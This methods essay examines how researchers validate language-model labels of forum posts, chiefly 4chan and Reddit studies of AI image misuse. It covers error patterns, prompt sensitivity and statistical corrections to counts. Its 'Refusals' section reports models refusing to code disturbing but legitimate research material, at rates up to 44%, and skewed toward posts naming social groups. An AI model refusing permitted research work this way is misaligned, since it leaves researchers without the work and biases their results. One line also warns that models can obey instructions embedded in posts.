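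| Study | Items checked | Machine's result | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medeiros and colleagues | 200 posts | Macro F1 of 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.71, on the 400 training posts |
| Cui and colleagues | 200 posts | Accuracy 95.0% | Not reported |
| Hoheisel and colleagues | 100 posts | Accuracy 83.0%, precision 84.4%, F1 83.7% | Not reported |
| Rowe and colleagues, filter | 100 posts | Precision 70%, recall 97% (unweighted) | 90.0% |
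| Rowe and colleagues, harm categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | Precision 89.2% | 71.7% |
| *Close to Human-Level Agreement* | 3,028 posts | Kappa of 0.54 and 0.62 | Kappa of 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, harm categories | 500 models | Precision 88.19%, recall 93.72% | 93.65% |

The 4chan checks are about as large as most of the others. The results can't be ranked, because the tasks differ and so does the score from giving every post the same label. Hoheisel and colleagues' model scored 83.0% on the cybercrime forum, where labelling every post "grey" would have scored about 41%, so it avoided about 71% of the errors made by that rule. Cui and colleagues' request detector scored 95.0%, and its equivalent figure is about 76%. With samples of 100 and 200 posts, the difference between 71% and 76% means very little.

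Four researchers hand-coded the 100 cybercrime posts and met several times to settle serious disagreements, but Hoheisel and colleagues don't report how often the coders disagreed. The interval for 83 out of 100 is 74% to 89%. Hoheisel and colleagues also labelled the same random 100 threads ten times. The runs agreed 95% of the time on average and never less than 92%, which measures the labels' consistency but not their accuracy.

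The high precision for Rowe and colleagues' harm categories calls for more caution. Two researchers looked at the labels the model had given to 60 posts and judged whether all, some or none were correct. They gave the same verdict 71.7% of the time, then discussed the rest and arrived at a precision of 89.2%. The precision is higher than the agreement rate because it measures the share of the model's labels that the researchers, having seen them, accepted after discussion. It doesn't show that the model outperformed the humans. There is also no recall figure, because the researchers judged only the labels the model had assigned and not the ones it had missed.

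Rowe and colleagues point out that 89.2% is over 52 times what random guessing among 59 labels would achieve, but random guessing is a weak baseline. The model labelled 45% of all posts as user frustration, so if that share is accurate, giving every post that label would be right nearly half the time.

Wang and colleagues ran the most informative check of the group. At each of two stages, two experts independently coded 500 randomly chosen items and then resolved their disagreements, and the published results include precision and recall as well as accuracy. These extra figures are most useful at the first stage, where GPT-5 had to decide whether an uploaded model could make images from text. It was 92.00% accurate, with 100% precision and 90.15% recall, so all 40 of its errors were misses. Readers can calculate from these figures that about 81% of the sample could make images from text,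 so answering "yes" every time would have been about 81% accurate. The same calculation isn't possible for the request detector on Adult Requests.

Even 500 random items were too few to check the rare categories. Wang and colleagues sorted the models into 17 harmful subcategories, and by GPT-5's counts, six were so rare that the sample would be expected to include less than one model from each. GPT-5 put only one model in the hate and extremism subcategory, and the chance that the sample included it was under 2%. The overall precision of 88.19% therefore describes the common categories, most of them sexual, and is no evidence about the rare ones.

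Hoheisel and colleagues left out comments because many were short and made little sense out of context. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the 83.0% comes from the posts that are easiest to understand. A check on 4chan should score short replies separately from longer posts, with enough of each to show whether the model labels the replies correctly or just gives them the most common label.

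## Where the labels go wrong

Labelling errors can be random or systematic. A random error, such as a model misreading a post because of a typo, could as easily have happened on a different post. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of post and in the same direction. Random errors can still distort the total for a rare label, but systematic errors can create a pattern that doesn't exist, and an overall accuracy score may not reveal them.

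Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used 1.25 million comments on news articles that crowdworkers had already rated, and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. People deep in a chain of replies say "you" more often because they are answering someone, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels. According to the crowd's labels, it fell by 0.12 points.

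Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Rerunning Haiku on a sample of the comments changed 2.4% of its flags but moved the trend by only 0.02 points per level. The rerun had little effect on the trend because its changes were scattered, whereas the errors over "you" tended to push the trend upward.

Neither 4chan study reports a test like this, although a similar error is easy to imagine. Cui and colleagues' prompt gives "please" as a typical sign of a request, and a model that relied on it too heavily would also flag "please stop bumping this thread". To check whether errors are more common in some groups of posts than in others, researchers can take only the posts that human coders left without the label and compare how often the model wrongly applies it in each group. If these false alarms are equally common in long and short threads, for example, they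 can't have created a difference between the two.

### Meaning outside the post

Without context, "overnight in the fridge" on a baking forum could be an answer, a question or a complaint, and "beginner's bread guide" could come from a teacher or a learner. This is probably one reason Medeiros and colleagues' intent labels scored lower than their keyword labels.

The obvious remedy is to supply the surrounding conversation. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which added context helped. Usernames and article titles raised F1 by 5 points in one study, and earlier replies raised it by 6 in another. But generic background information made little difference or lowered the scores.

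Even the right context can make a systematic error worse. When Yue showed Haiku the comment each reply was answering, the false rise in toxicity among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Seeing that comment also made the tendency of toxic comments to attract toxic replies look stronger in human ratings but weaker in every model's ratings. In a validation test, human coders and models should therefore see the same context, or some of the apparent errors will come from the difference in what they saw.

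Cui and colleagues used face matching to find fulfilled requests. They point out that it misses images with unclear faces, so the true response rate is probably higher than their estimate. But they don't describe any check that the matching image came after the request. Someone who sees an image and asks for another of the same person could be counted as having received a response. Comparing the times of the posts would fix this.

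### Slang and irony

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested language models on the slang of an incel forum and a white supremacist one. Llama 3.3 translated one phrase as people "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage", when on the incel forum it means committing mass murder. When the prompt contained no example posts, experts judged 44.7% of the model's definitions of incel terms to be correct. With ten posts that used the term, the figure was 90.3%.

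This suggests that researchers should collect unfamiliar words from the board and give the model several posts containing each one, or a glossary that a person has checked. Examples were less useful for deciding whether a word was slang at all. They helped most models find more real terms but also increased false alarms. The best F1 scores on that task were 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for the other forum. Newer models may have learned more of these words, but no model can have learned a term that users coined after its training.

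Keyword rules are more fragile because users freely combine common word parts into new words. Of the 1,401 incel terms that de Kock and colleagues' experts confirmed, 570 contained one of seven such parts. Medeiros and colleagues used rules that match whole words. On a baking forum, a rule of this kind for "crust" would miss "crustmaxxing" and other new compounds. Matching parts of words would catch these posts, along with some irrelevant ones.

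Word lists also become less accurate over time, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how they miss new insults and flag old words whose meaning has changed. Medeiros and colleagues' 200 held-out posts would be about 36 a month if spread evenly, too few to show whether the rules worked less well by November. *Hatevolution* (2025) tests 20 language models on hate speech from successive years and on newly coined words. A study of 4chan could similarly hand-code a fresh sample every month and score each month separately.

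Irony causes a different sort of mistake. "Another brick, somebody call Michelin" insults a baker's loaf, but a literal reading makes it praise. *Sarc7* (2025) notes that language models generally classify sarcasm poorly because it depends on tone and shared context, although the evidence it cites is from 2024. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes a Reddit dataset that keeps the structure of each conversation and avoids some of the guesswork by using the "/s" that writers add to mark their own sarcasm.

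Medeiros and colleagues found that 89.7% of reactions to posts sharing a LoRA were positive, but mistaking sarcasm for praise could have inflated that figure. The reverse mistake is presumably much rarer. They don't give a separate score for the praise label. Hand-coding a hundred "praise" posts, reading each one in its thread, would show how serious the problem is.

### Boasts and hypotheticals

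A user who writes "I sold 400 loaves last weekend" may be telling the truth, joking or lying, but if the codebook has a label for sellers, the post will probably get it. Medeiros and colleagues quote a user who claims to have made models of every girl they know, as an example of members expressing the ability to target private individuals. The post is good evidence that the user wanted to be seen as someone who had done this, but the text alone isn't enough to tell whether the models exist.

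Researchers can reduce errors from false boasts by giving claims their own label or by requiring observable evidence. For example, Cui and colleagues counted a request as fulfilled only after looking for a matching image. Neither 4chan study estimates how many boasts are true.

Hypothetical posts need a rule as well. In their study of complaints about AI, Rowe and colleagues included hypothetical harms only when the writer clearly expressed distress, such as anxiety or dread. That rule suits a study of how people feel about AI. A study of misuse should probably exclude questions like "what would happen if someone did this?" but include requests phrased as hypotheticals. The codebook should give an example of each.

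It can also be unclear who did what a post describes. Rowe and colleagues had a language model record who was using the AI tool in each post, and their reviewers accepted only 67% of its answers, the lowest rate among the six kinds of description. The reviewers also agreed with each other least often on this question, because many posts were vague enough to have several valid readings. An "unclear" option would be more honest than a forced choice in such cases.

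### Offensive posts and rare labels

Labelling models often confuse rude posts with hate speech or threats. "Your sourdough is a bloody disgrace", for example, is rude but neither hateful nor threatening. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets by a detector's hate score and found that, on average across languages, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful. *Beyond the pale* (2026) used several models to find extremist texts in language models' training data. At best, about half of the texts a model returned proved to be extremist on close reading.

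Obscene language is routine on a board like Adult Requests, so vulgarity is almost no help in telling whether a post is a request. Excluding compliments in the prompt, as Cui and colleagues did, may not be enough. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models rules that forbade some behaviour and allowed the rest, such as a ban on certain kinds of hate in a news livestream. The models often had trouble when the rules allowed something they had been trained to treat as harmful.

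Rowe and colleagues read their filter's mistakes, found that it was flagging posts that contained only generic complaints about account access or company policy, and changed the prompt to exclude them. The final filter's precision was still only 70%, partly because they preferred false alarms to misses at that stage.

Prompted models also tend to overlook rare labels, a weakness they share with small classifiers like SetFit. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find every kind of harm in a text. Its micro F1, which pools all the decisions and so mostly reflects common labels, was 0.79. Its macro F1, which counts every label equally, was 0.54. The test set had 575 examples of insults but only 34 of drug abuse. Three language models supplied most of the reference labels, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed, so errors in those labels could explain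 part of the gap.

A post on the baking forum might ask for a recipe, insult another baker and link to a shop. A model that has to return all the labels at once could easily record the request and the insult but miss the advertisement. Asking about advertisements in a separate prompt should help, though Dong and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on these texts. On 4chan, the labels for posts about private individuals are most at risk of being missed in this way.

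### Refusals

Language models sometimes refuse to label disturbing posts, a problem that trained classifiers and keyword rules don't have. If researchers drop the refused posts, they lose the ones most likely to matter.

*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports an extreme rate of refusal. Researchers used language models to code interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused to process an average of 44% of each request. They often refused passages about sexual activity and race, which were central to the original study. The share of refusals had almost no correlation with the study's measures of coding quality, so a good score on the remaining text did not mean that little was missing.

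Current models refuse labelling tasks too. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), GPT-5 refused 261 posts, or 22.16% of a hate-speech detection test. Sensitive words could trigger a refusal even in harmless posts, including ones that argued against hate. The rate fell to 6.54% when the researchers had the model weigh evidence for and against a post being hateful, which would still leave about 77 posts unlabelled.

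Refusals also depend on the subject. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting offensive posts in neutral language, which is a different task from labelling but uses similar material. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and were highest on the dataset that named social groups most often. A researcher who dropped the refused posts would have too few posts about those groups.

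The company hosting a model may also run its own filter, which can block a post whatever the model would have answered. Chou and colleagues counted the blocked posts in their Bluesky tests:

| Model | Host | Rude | Intolerant | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Microsoft | 136 | 130 | 255 |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft | 138 | 135 | 324 |
| Grok 4 | Microsoft | 138 | 134 | 279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |

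The number of blocked posts depends far more on the host than on the model. Chou and colleagues treated every blocked post as a violation. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) makes a similar assumption about refusals, that the filter responds to content that breaks the hate-speech policy. Counting blocked posts as violations is less harmful than dropping them, but it adds a false alarm whenever a filter blocks an innocent post.

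Suppose 100 posts out of 1,000 are requests, and a model refuses to label 30 of them and 20 of the others. If it labels the rest correctly, dropping the refusals gives a prevalence of 70 ÷ 950, or 7.4%. Counting every refusal as a request gives 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%. Reading the 50 refused posts takes a few minutes and gives the right answer, 10%. If there are too many to read, researchers can send them to an open-weight model on their own computer, then hand-code a random sample of the posts it also refuses.

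Cui and colleagues don't report how many posts GPT-4o-mini refused to label or a filter blocked. If their program treated any answer other than YES as NO, the count would be most likely to miss the most explicit requests. Publishing the number of refused and blocked posts would show how many this could affect.

### Changes to the prompt, the definition or the model

Rewording a prompt can change many labels, even when the rewording is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several such rewordings of one prompt. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points. A version with restructured clauses differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points.

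Some rewordings of a labelling prompt may change its meaning more than the writer intends. For example, changing "label posts that request a recipe" to "label posts containing a recipe request" could add replies that quote somebody else's request. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that even prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, mainly in tasks that called for interpretation.

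A better prompt can improve accuracy modestly. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to label which side Reddit comments took on the Israel–Gaza war. On 1,057 test comments, the model was 86.96% accurate with a carefully engineered prompt and 83.55% accurate with a simple one, a difference of 36 comments. Even with the better prompt, it labelled slightly too many comments "undefined" instead of assigning them to a side.

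Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of concepts such as hate speech and terrorism. For all six concepts and all three models, switching between defensible definitions changed more labels on average than paraphrasing one of them. They recommend reporting both figures. The paraphrase figure shows how much the labels change when the meaning stays the same. If a new definition changes no more labels than a paraphrase does, the model may be ignoring the definition and using its own idea of the concept.

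Cui and colleagues count online influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, but the prompts for their celebrity classifier mention only "a celebrity or famous person" and tell Gemini to answer yes only when very confident. Gemini is unlikely to recognise most people with 12,000 followers, and anyone it doesn't recognise counts as a non-celebrity. This error biases the results toward the paper's main finding, that most targets are not celebrities. The classifier was 88% accurate on 100 hand-labelled images, with a Wilson interval of 80% to 93%, but Cui and colleagues don't say which way the 12 errors went or how many of the images showed minor influencers.

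The same prompt can also behave differently on a new model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025, and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of it and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A researcher who switched between them partway through a study could mistake the difference for a change in what people were posting. Many researchers will soon have to switch tools, because Perspective, the Google service behind much of the published research on online toxicity, closes at the end of 2026. Yue's results show that language models can produce a different trend from the same comments.

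Researchers who can't keep a copy of the old model can label the same hand-coded posts with both versions before switching. If the labels differ, they should relabel the whole collection with the new version.

### Bots and machine-written posts

If an advertiser posts forty versions of the same bread-knife recommendation, a labeller could classify every one correctly and the total would still misrepresent how many people like the knife. Medeiros and colleagues found more than 380 replies containing referral links under a Reddit post promoting a commercial app. Some users replied up to ten times in quick succession, and the researchers suspected that bots were behind some of the activity.

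Counting accounts as well as posts helps on Reddit but rarely on 4chan. Researchers can still merge near-identical texts, although this would also merge posts from the many people who write only "please".

Detecting AI-written text is harder. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored each comment for how likely it was to be human-written and treated those below the 30th percentile as AI-assisted. These comments were longer and used more passive verbs. A percentile cut-off selects about the same share of comments however many are AI-written, so it can help compare the two groups but can't show how common AI-written posts are. Most 4chan posts are also probably too short for a detector to judge.

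A language model can also treat text in a post as an instruction, so researchers should clearly separate the post from the rest of the prompt and read any answer in an unexpected format.

### Moving a classifier from 4chan to Reddit

Medeiros and colleagues' 4chan classifier worked poorly on Reddit's longer and more varied posts, although they report no score. The vocabulary also differed, with 1,049 mentions of the /b/ users' favourite image model in their thread and only 18 in the Reddit posts and comments.

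Medeiros and colleagues judged that labelling Reddit posts reliably would take a much larger and different effort, so they limited the Reddit analysis to posts that mentioned commercial apps, which they could find by searching for about fifty names. This was sensible because an app's name means much the same thing on any site.

Medeiros and colleagues conclude that technical teaching is concentrated on 4chan and commercial promotion on Reddit. Their large machine-labelled datasets don't test this, because they count educators only on 4chan and promotion, specifically of apps, only on Reddit. The contrast therefore relies on their early reading of a few hundred posts from each site. It may well be correct, though they also saw people answering technical questions on Reddit.

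Prompted models may be easier to move to new data, since researchers can rewrite the instructions without retraining the model. *Whose Side Are You On?* reports that its labeller, with an adjusted prompt, was 91.89% accurate on another study's comments about Donald Trump. That was an easier test than moving from 4chan to Reddit, because the labeller had a clear question to answer about which side each writer took.

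De Kock and colleagues offer a way to improve trained classifiers that takes less labour than hand-coding thousands of posts. They first trained a model to predict missing words in millions of unlabelled forum posts, then trained it on labelled examples of radical content. The first stage helped raise macro F1 by 3.6 points on one task and 5.2 on another, and it helped even when the forum posts came from an unrelated ideology.

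### What a second model can catch

A majority vote works well when the models' errors are unrelated. If three models each mislabel 10% of posts independently, at least two will be wrong on the same post only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will also be wrong on 10% of posts.

In practice, models make many of the same errors. Yue tested seven language models, and all of them flagged too many comments containing "you". When each flagged as many comments as the crowd had, it flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. A vote among the seven would keep most of the false trend. A single filter would often decide a vote among the three models that Chou and colleagues ran through Microsoft.

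Disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which posts people should read. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 language models and three human coders 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that the human coders also disagreed on. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the human coders and between them and the models, which suggests that the codebook caused some of the disagreement.

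*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) pooled several models' labels for harmful election posts and used crowdworkers to check a random sample. The random sample matters because all the models may make the same mistake.

| Error | Usual direction | Would a second model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image or reply | Toward the most common label | Only if it receives the missing context |
| Unclear intent | Either way | Often, because the models tend to disagree |
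| New slang | Misses | Only if it knows the term |
| Sarcasm | Toward praise | Sometimes |
| Boasts | False alarms | No, because every model reads the same claim |
| Rude but irrelevant posts | False alarms | Rarely |
| Rare labels | Misses | Partly, if the models miss different posts |
| Refusals | Misses among the worst posts | Yes, if it runs behind a different filter |
| Prompt wording | Either way | A second prompt is a better test |
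| Repeated posts by bots | Inflated totals | No |

Labelling the posts with a second model would cost a few dollars for a study the size of Cui and colleagues'. If the two models' labels differed on 5% of the 80,366 posts, researchers would have about 4,000 to read, which would take 11 hours at ten seconds each. Those without the time could read a random 400 of them, plus 400 of the posts on which the labels matched.

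## Turning imperfect labels into counts and trends

Researchers who know how often a model misses posts and how often it raises false alarms can correct its count with some simple algebra.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let π be the true prevalence of a label, Se the model's recall (sensitivity) and Sp its specificity. The model flags a share Se of the posts that deserve the label, which make up π of the collection. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the other posts, which make up 1 − π. The observed rate p, the share of all posts that the model flags, is the sum of the two:

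p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Grouping the terms that contain π gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)π + (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives:

π = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is standard in epidemiology, where disease tests are also imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for labels from language models. In the earlier example, the model flagged 60 of 1,000 posts, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.979. The correction gives (0.060 + 0.979 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.979 − 1) = 5.0%, which is the true prevalence.

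*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many skills (add-on packages for AI agents) have security flaws. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a check of 200 skills, it flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of the 137 others. The corrected prevalence is 26.5%, close to the original figure because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. The error rates were estimated from only 63 and 137 skills, and allowing for that gives a margin of about five percentage points on either side of the 26.5%.

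The correction works badly when Se + Sp − 1 is small, because it divides by this quantity and so magnifies every error in the estimates. The quantity is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that flags posts at random. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the interval can widen sharply when it is near 0.

The correction also fails when the model flags fewer posts than its false alarms alone should produce, because the corrected prevalence is then negative. This could happen in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%). The study sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. Such a zero means only that similar pairs are too rare for the model to measure. To get its intervals, the study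 repeatedly redrew the error rates and resampled whole papers, since pairs from the same paper resemble each other. The equivalent on 4chan would be to resample whole threads.

Cui and colleagues report accuracy but not recall or specificity, and accuracy alone limits how far off their count can be. The observed rate minus the true rate equals false alarms minus misses, each as a share of all posts. With 95.0% accuracy, false alarms and misses add up to 5% of posts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 26%, compared with the 21.00% they observed. That is about 12,900 to 20,900 requests, compared with the 16,876 they report. The accuracy was measured on only 200 posts and could be as low as 91%, which would widen the range to between 12% and 30%.

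### Are the 4chan counts lower bounds?

Medeiros and colleagues say that most of their classifier's errors are missed labels, and conclude that their counts are "conservative lower bounds". But the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common a label is, so it doesn't follow that the count for every label is a lower bound.

They publish F1 scores without recall or specificity, so the error rates below are only illustrative. Suppose recall is 0.70 and specificity is 0.998, so the classifier misses three in ten of the posts it should flag and wrongly flags two in a thousand of the others.

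| Share of all posts | Common label | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve the label | 8% | 0.5% |
| Missed | 2.40% | 0.150% |
| False alarms | 0.18% | 0.199% |
| Observed rate | 5.78% | 0.549% |

For the common label, the classifier misses 13 posts for every false alarm, so the count is much too low. For the rare label, the same classifier raises more false alarms than it misses posts, so the count is too high. The count goes from too low to too high when prevalence falls below about 0.66%. A researcher who checked the classifier on a sample full of common labels would find that most errors were misses, but would be wrong to treat the rare label's count as a minimum.

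Several of the labels on /b/ are this rare. SetFit labelled 1,241 posts, or 0.44%, as sharing a resource. If that were the true number and recall were 0.70, the classifier would have missed 372 of them. Just 372 false alarms among the more than 280,000 other posts would bring the count back up to 1,241, and any more would make it an overcount. At that rate, a random sample of 200 posts would contain a false alarm only about a quarter of the time, so the held-out sample could hardly detect the problem.

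The Rogan–Gladen correction can't give a reliable estimate for the rare label unless researchers know the specificity very precisely. With a specificity of 0.998, it converts the observed 0.549% back to 0.50%. If the specificity were 0.996, the corrected figure would be 0.21%, and at 0.994 it would be negative. To tell 0.998 from 0.996, researchers would have to distinguish 10 false alarms from 20 among 5,000 posts.

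A real lower bound is much easier to get. Researchers can read a random sample of the flagged posts and multiply the number flagged by the precision they find. For the 1,241 resource-sharing labels mentioned earlier, this gives about 993 posts, and at least 920 or so after allowing for the size of the sample. Posts the classifier missed could only add to this.

A percentage can be too high even when the counts behind it are lower bounds. Medeiros and colleagues found that 96.3% of requests got no reply containing media or a resource, but this figure is too high if the classifier missed some such replies. They also found that 40 of the 71 named users who began posting their own images (56.3%) had previously interacted with an educator. They suggest this percentage may be a lower bound because they couldn't observe people who had made the same change before June. But including those people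 would raise the 71 as well as the 40, and if a smaller share of them had interacted with an educator, the true percentage would be lower.

They are right, though, that total activity is probably larger than they report, whatever errors the classifier made, because the counts leave out other threads and all pictures.

### Hand-coded rates against machine-labelled rates

Several labels are much more common among the 400 hand-coded posts than in the machine-labelled collection, which is what low recall for those labels would produce.

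| Label | Method | Hand-coded posts | Whole collection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing content | SetFit | 30.75% | 39.51% | 0.8 |
| Requesting an image | SetFit | 13.50% | 6.27% | 2.2 |
| LoRA | Keywords | 17.25% | 4.90% | 3.5 |
| Model | Keywords | 12.25% | 3.55% | 3.5 |
| Educator | SetFit | 11.75% | 1.30% | 9 |
| Responding to a request | SetFit | 12.00% | 1.29% | 9 |
| Sharing a resource | SetFit | 8.00% | 0.44% | 18 |

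The hand-coded sample was enriched with posts that mention resources, so its rates should be higher for labels connected with resources. If false alarms are few, the ratio in the last column is roughly the enrichment divided by the recall. An 18-fold drop could come from heavy enrichment and perfect recall, or from mild enrichment and terrible recall:

| Enrichment | Recall | Posts that really share a resource |
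|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | 100% | 1,240 |
| 9-fold | 50% | 2,500 |
| 3.5-fold | 19% | 6,450 |

There is some reason to suspect low recall. A post that shares a resource nearly always mentions one, so a sample that favours posts mentioning resources should over-represent both kinds of post by a similar factor. The labels for LoRAs and models suggest this factor was about 3.5. But the sampling may have favoured posts with links or detailed instructions, which would over-represent sharing more than mentioning. The keyword rules may also have wrongly flagged posts in the full collection, which would make 3.5 too low. Medeiros and colleagues don't describe the sampling in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

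A random sample would show which count is closer to the truth, because it isn't enriched. Among 1,000 random posts, coders should find about four that share a resource if the machine's count is right, and about 23 if the true number is 6,450. Reading all 1,000 would take one person less than three hours.

The published figures show that the classifier failed on one label. The codebook treats anyone with a username as a veteran, and a veteran who posts generated images gets a combined label. Coders applied this label to 47 of the 400 posts they read, but SetFit applied it to only 45 of all 282,154 posts, which include those 400. By the paper's other figures, people with usernames made about 4,400 of the posts that share generated images, so SetFit found around 1% of what it should have. This is probably because it read only the text of the posts, not the usernames. The paper's total for veterans,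 22,568 posts, is far larger than SetFit's labels would give, so Medeiros and colleagues presumably counted usernames directly.

### Combining hand-coded posts with machine labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction goes through recall and specificity. More recent methods skip them and use the hand-coded posts to estimate the error in the count directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate for an average or a percentage:

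estimate = machine's rate on the whole collection − (machine's rate − true rate, both on the hand-coded posts)

Suppose a model flags 21% of the posts on a board with 80,000 posts. Coders then label 200 random posts without seeing its answers. The model flagged 38 of these posts, 36 of them correctly, and missed 8 requests. The coders found 44 requests, or 22% of the sample, compared with the model's 19%. The model's rate on the sample is three points too low, so the estimate for the board is 21% plus three points, or 24%.

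The 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ *n* + variance of the machine's labels ÷ *N*)

Here *n* is the number of hand-coded posts and *N* the number of other posts. The error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. With 2 false alarms and 8 misses, the variance of the errors is 0.049. The second term is negligible because *N* is large. The interval is 24% ± 3.1 points, or about 21% to 27%.

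The 200 hand-coded posts alone would give an estimate of 22% ± 5.7 points. Coders would have to label about 700 posts to match the precision of the combined estimate. The combined estimate is more precise because the model is right on 95% of posts, so its errors, which are all the coders have to measure, vary much less than the labels themselves. The method requires the hand-coded posts to be a random sample of the same collection, but it doesn't need any assumption about why the model makes mistakes.

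A poor model could make the combined estimate worse than the hand-coded one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the machine's labels by a weight λ. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the hand-coded posts, and at λ = 1 it is the same as the version above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ its variance is no higher than with the hand-coded posts alone. In this example the best value is about 0.9, and the estimate becomes 22% + 0.9 × (21% − 19%) = 23.8%.

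The simple interval fails for rare labels. The rare label in the earlier table has a true rate of 0.5% and an observed rate of 0.549%. About half of all random samples of 200 posts would contain no model errors. The estimated variance of the errors would then be zero, and the interval would run from 0.52% to 0.58%, which looks very precise but excludes the true rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that don't depend on this approximation, but with so few posts they would presumably be very wide.

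For rare labels it is better to sample unevenly. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning, which allows this as long as researchers know each post's chance of selection and no post's chance is zero. Every post receives a corrected label:

corrected label = prediction + (true label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

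Posts that nobody hand-coded keep their prediction. In the simplest case, the prediction is the machine's label. In the full method, a model trained on the hand-coded posts makes the prediction from the machine's label and other information, such as the date. Each post's prediction comes from a version of the model that was not trained on that post.

Suppose coders read 200 of the 1,241 posts that SetFit labelled as sharing a resource and 3,000 of the other 280,913. They find 40 false alarms and 12 misses. Each false alarm stands for 1,241 ÷ 200 = 6.2 posts, and each miss for 280,913 ÷ 3,000 = 93.6 posts. The corrected count is:

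1,241 − 40 × 6.2 + 12 × 93.6 ≈ 2,120

That is 0.75% of the collection, with an interval from roughly 1,480 to 2,750. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 12 misses, so any extra reading should go to the posts that SetFit didn't label.

Cui and colleagues drew their 200 posts at random from the whole board, so they could correct their count now by reporting how many of the ten errors were false alarms.

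The benefit depends on how good the labels are. Egami and colleagues estimated how common various categories were in sets of about 500 texts, using an older open-weight model and 100 hand-coded texts. The table shows the typical error of each method in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Machine labels only | Hand-coded only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
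| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For toxicity, the machine labels were useless, and combining them with hand-coding was barely better than hand-coding alone. For misinformation, combining the two improved the estimate about as much as hand-coding 35 more texts. For emotion, the uncorrected machine labels happened to be the most accurate because their errors mostly cancelled out. But nobody could know that without hand-coding, and the 95% intervals from machine labels alone contained the true value only 67% of the time. Current models are considerably more accurate than the one in this test, so the combined method should now save more hand-coding.

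*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using realistic numbers of expert labels. It found a trade-off between bias and variance and did not conclude that either method was better overall. According to *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), the benchmark shows that design-based supervised learning is often more efficient, depending on the setting. For a single percentage from a random sample, the two methods are nearly the same calculation.

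All of this treats the hand-coded labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* extends the method to imperfect hand-coded labels by having someone recheck a random part of the hand-coded sample and applying the same kind of correction again. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) tries to do without hand-coded labels by combining several imperfect measurements. Any such method has to assume something about how the errors of different models are related, and models can easily share a mistake. Yue found that seven models all overreacted to the word "you".

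### Trends and comparisons between groups

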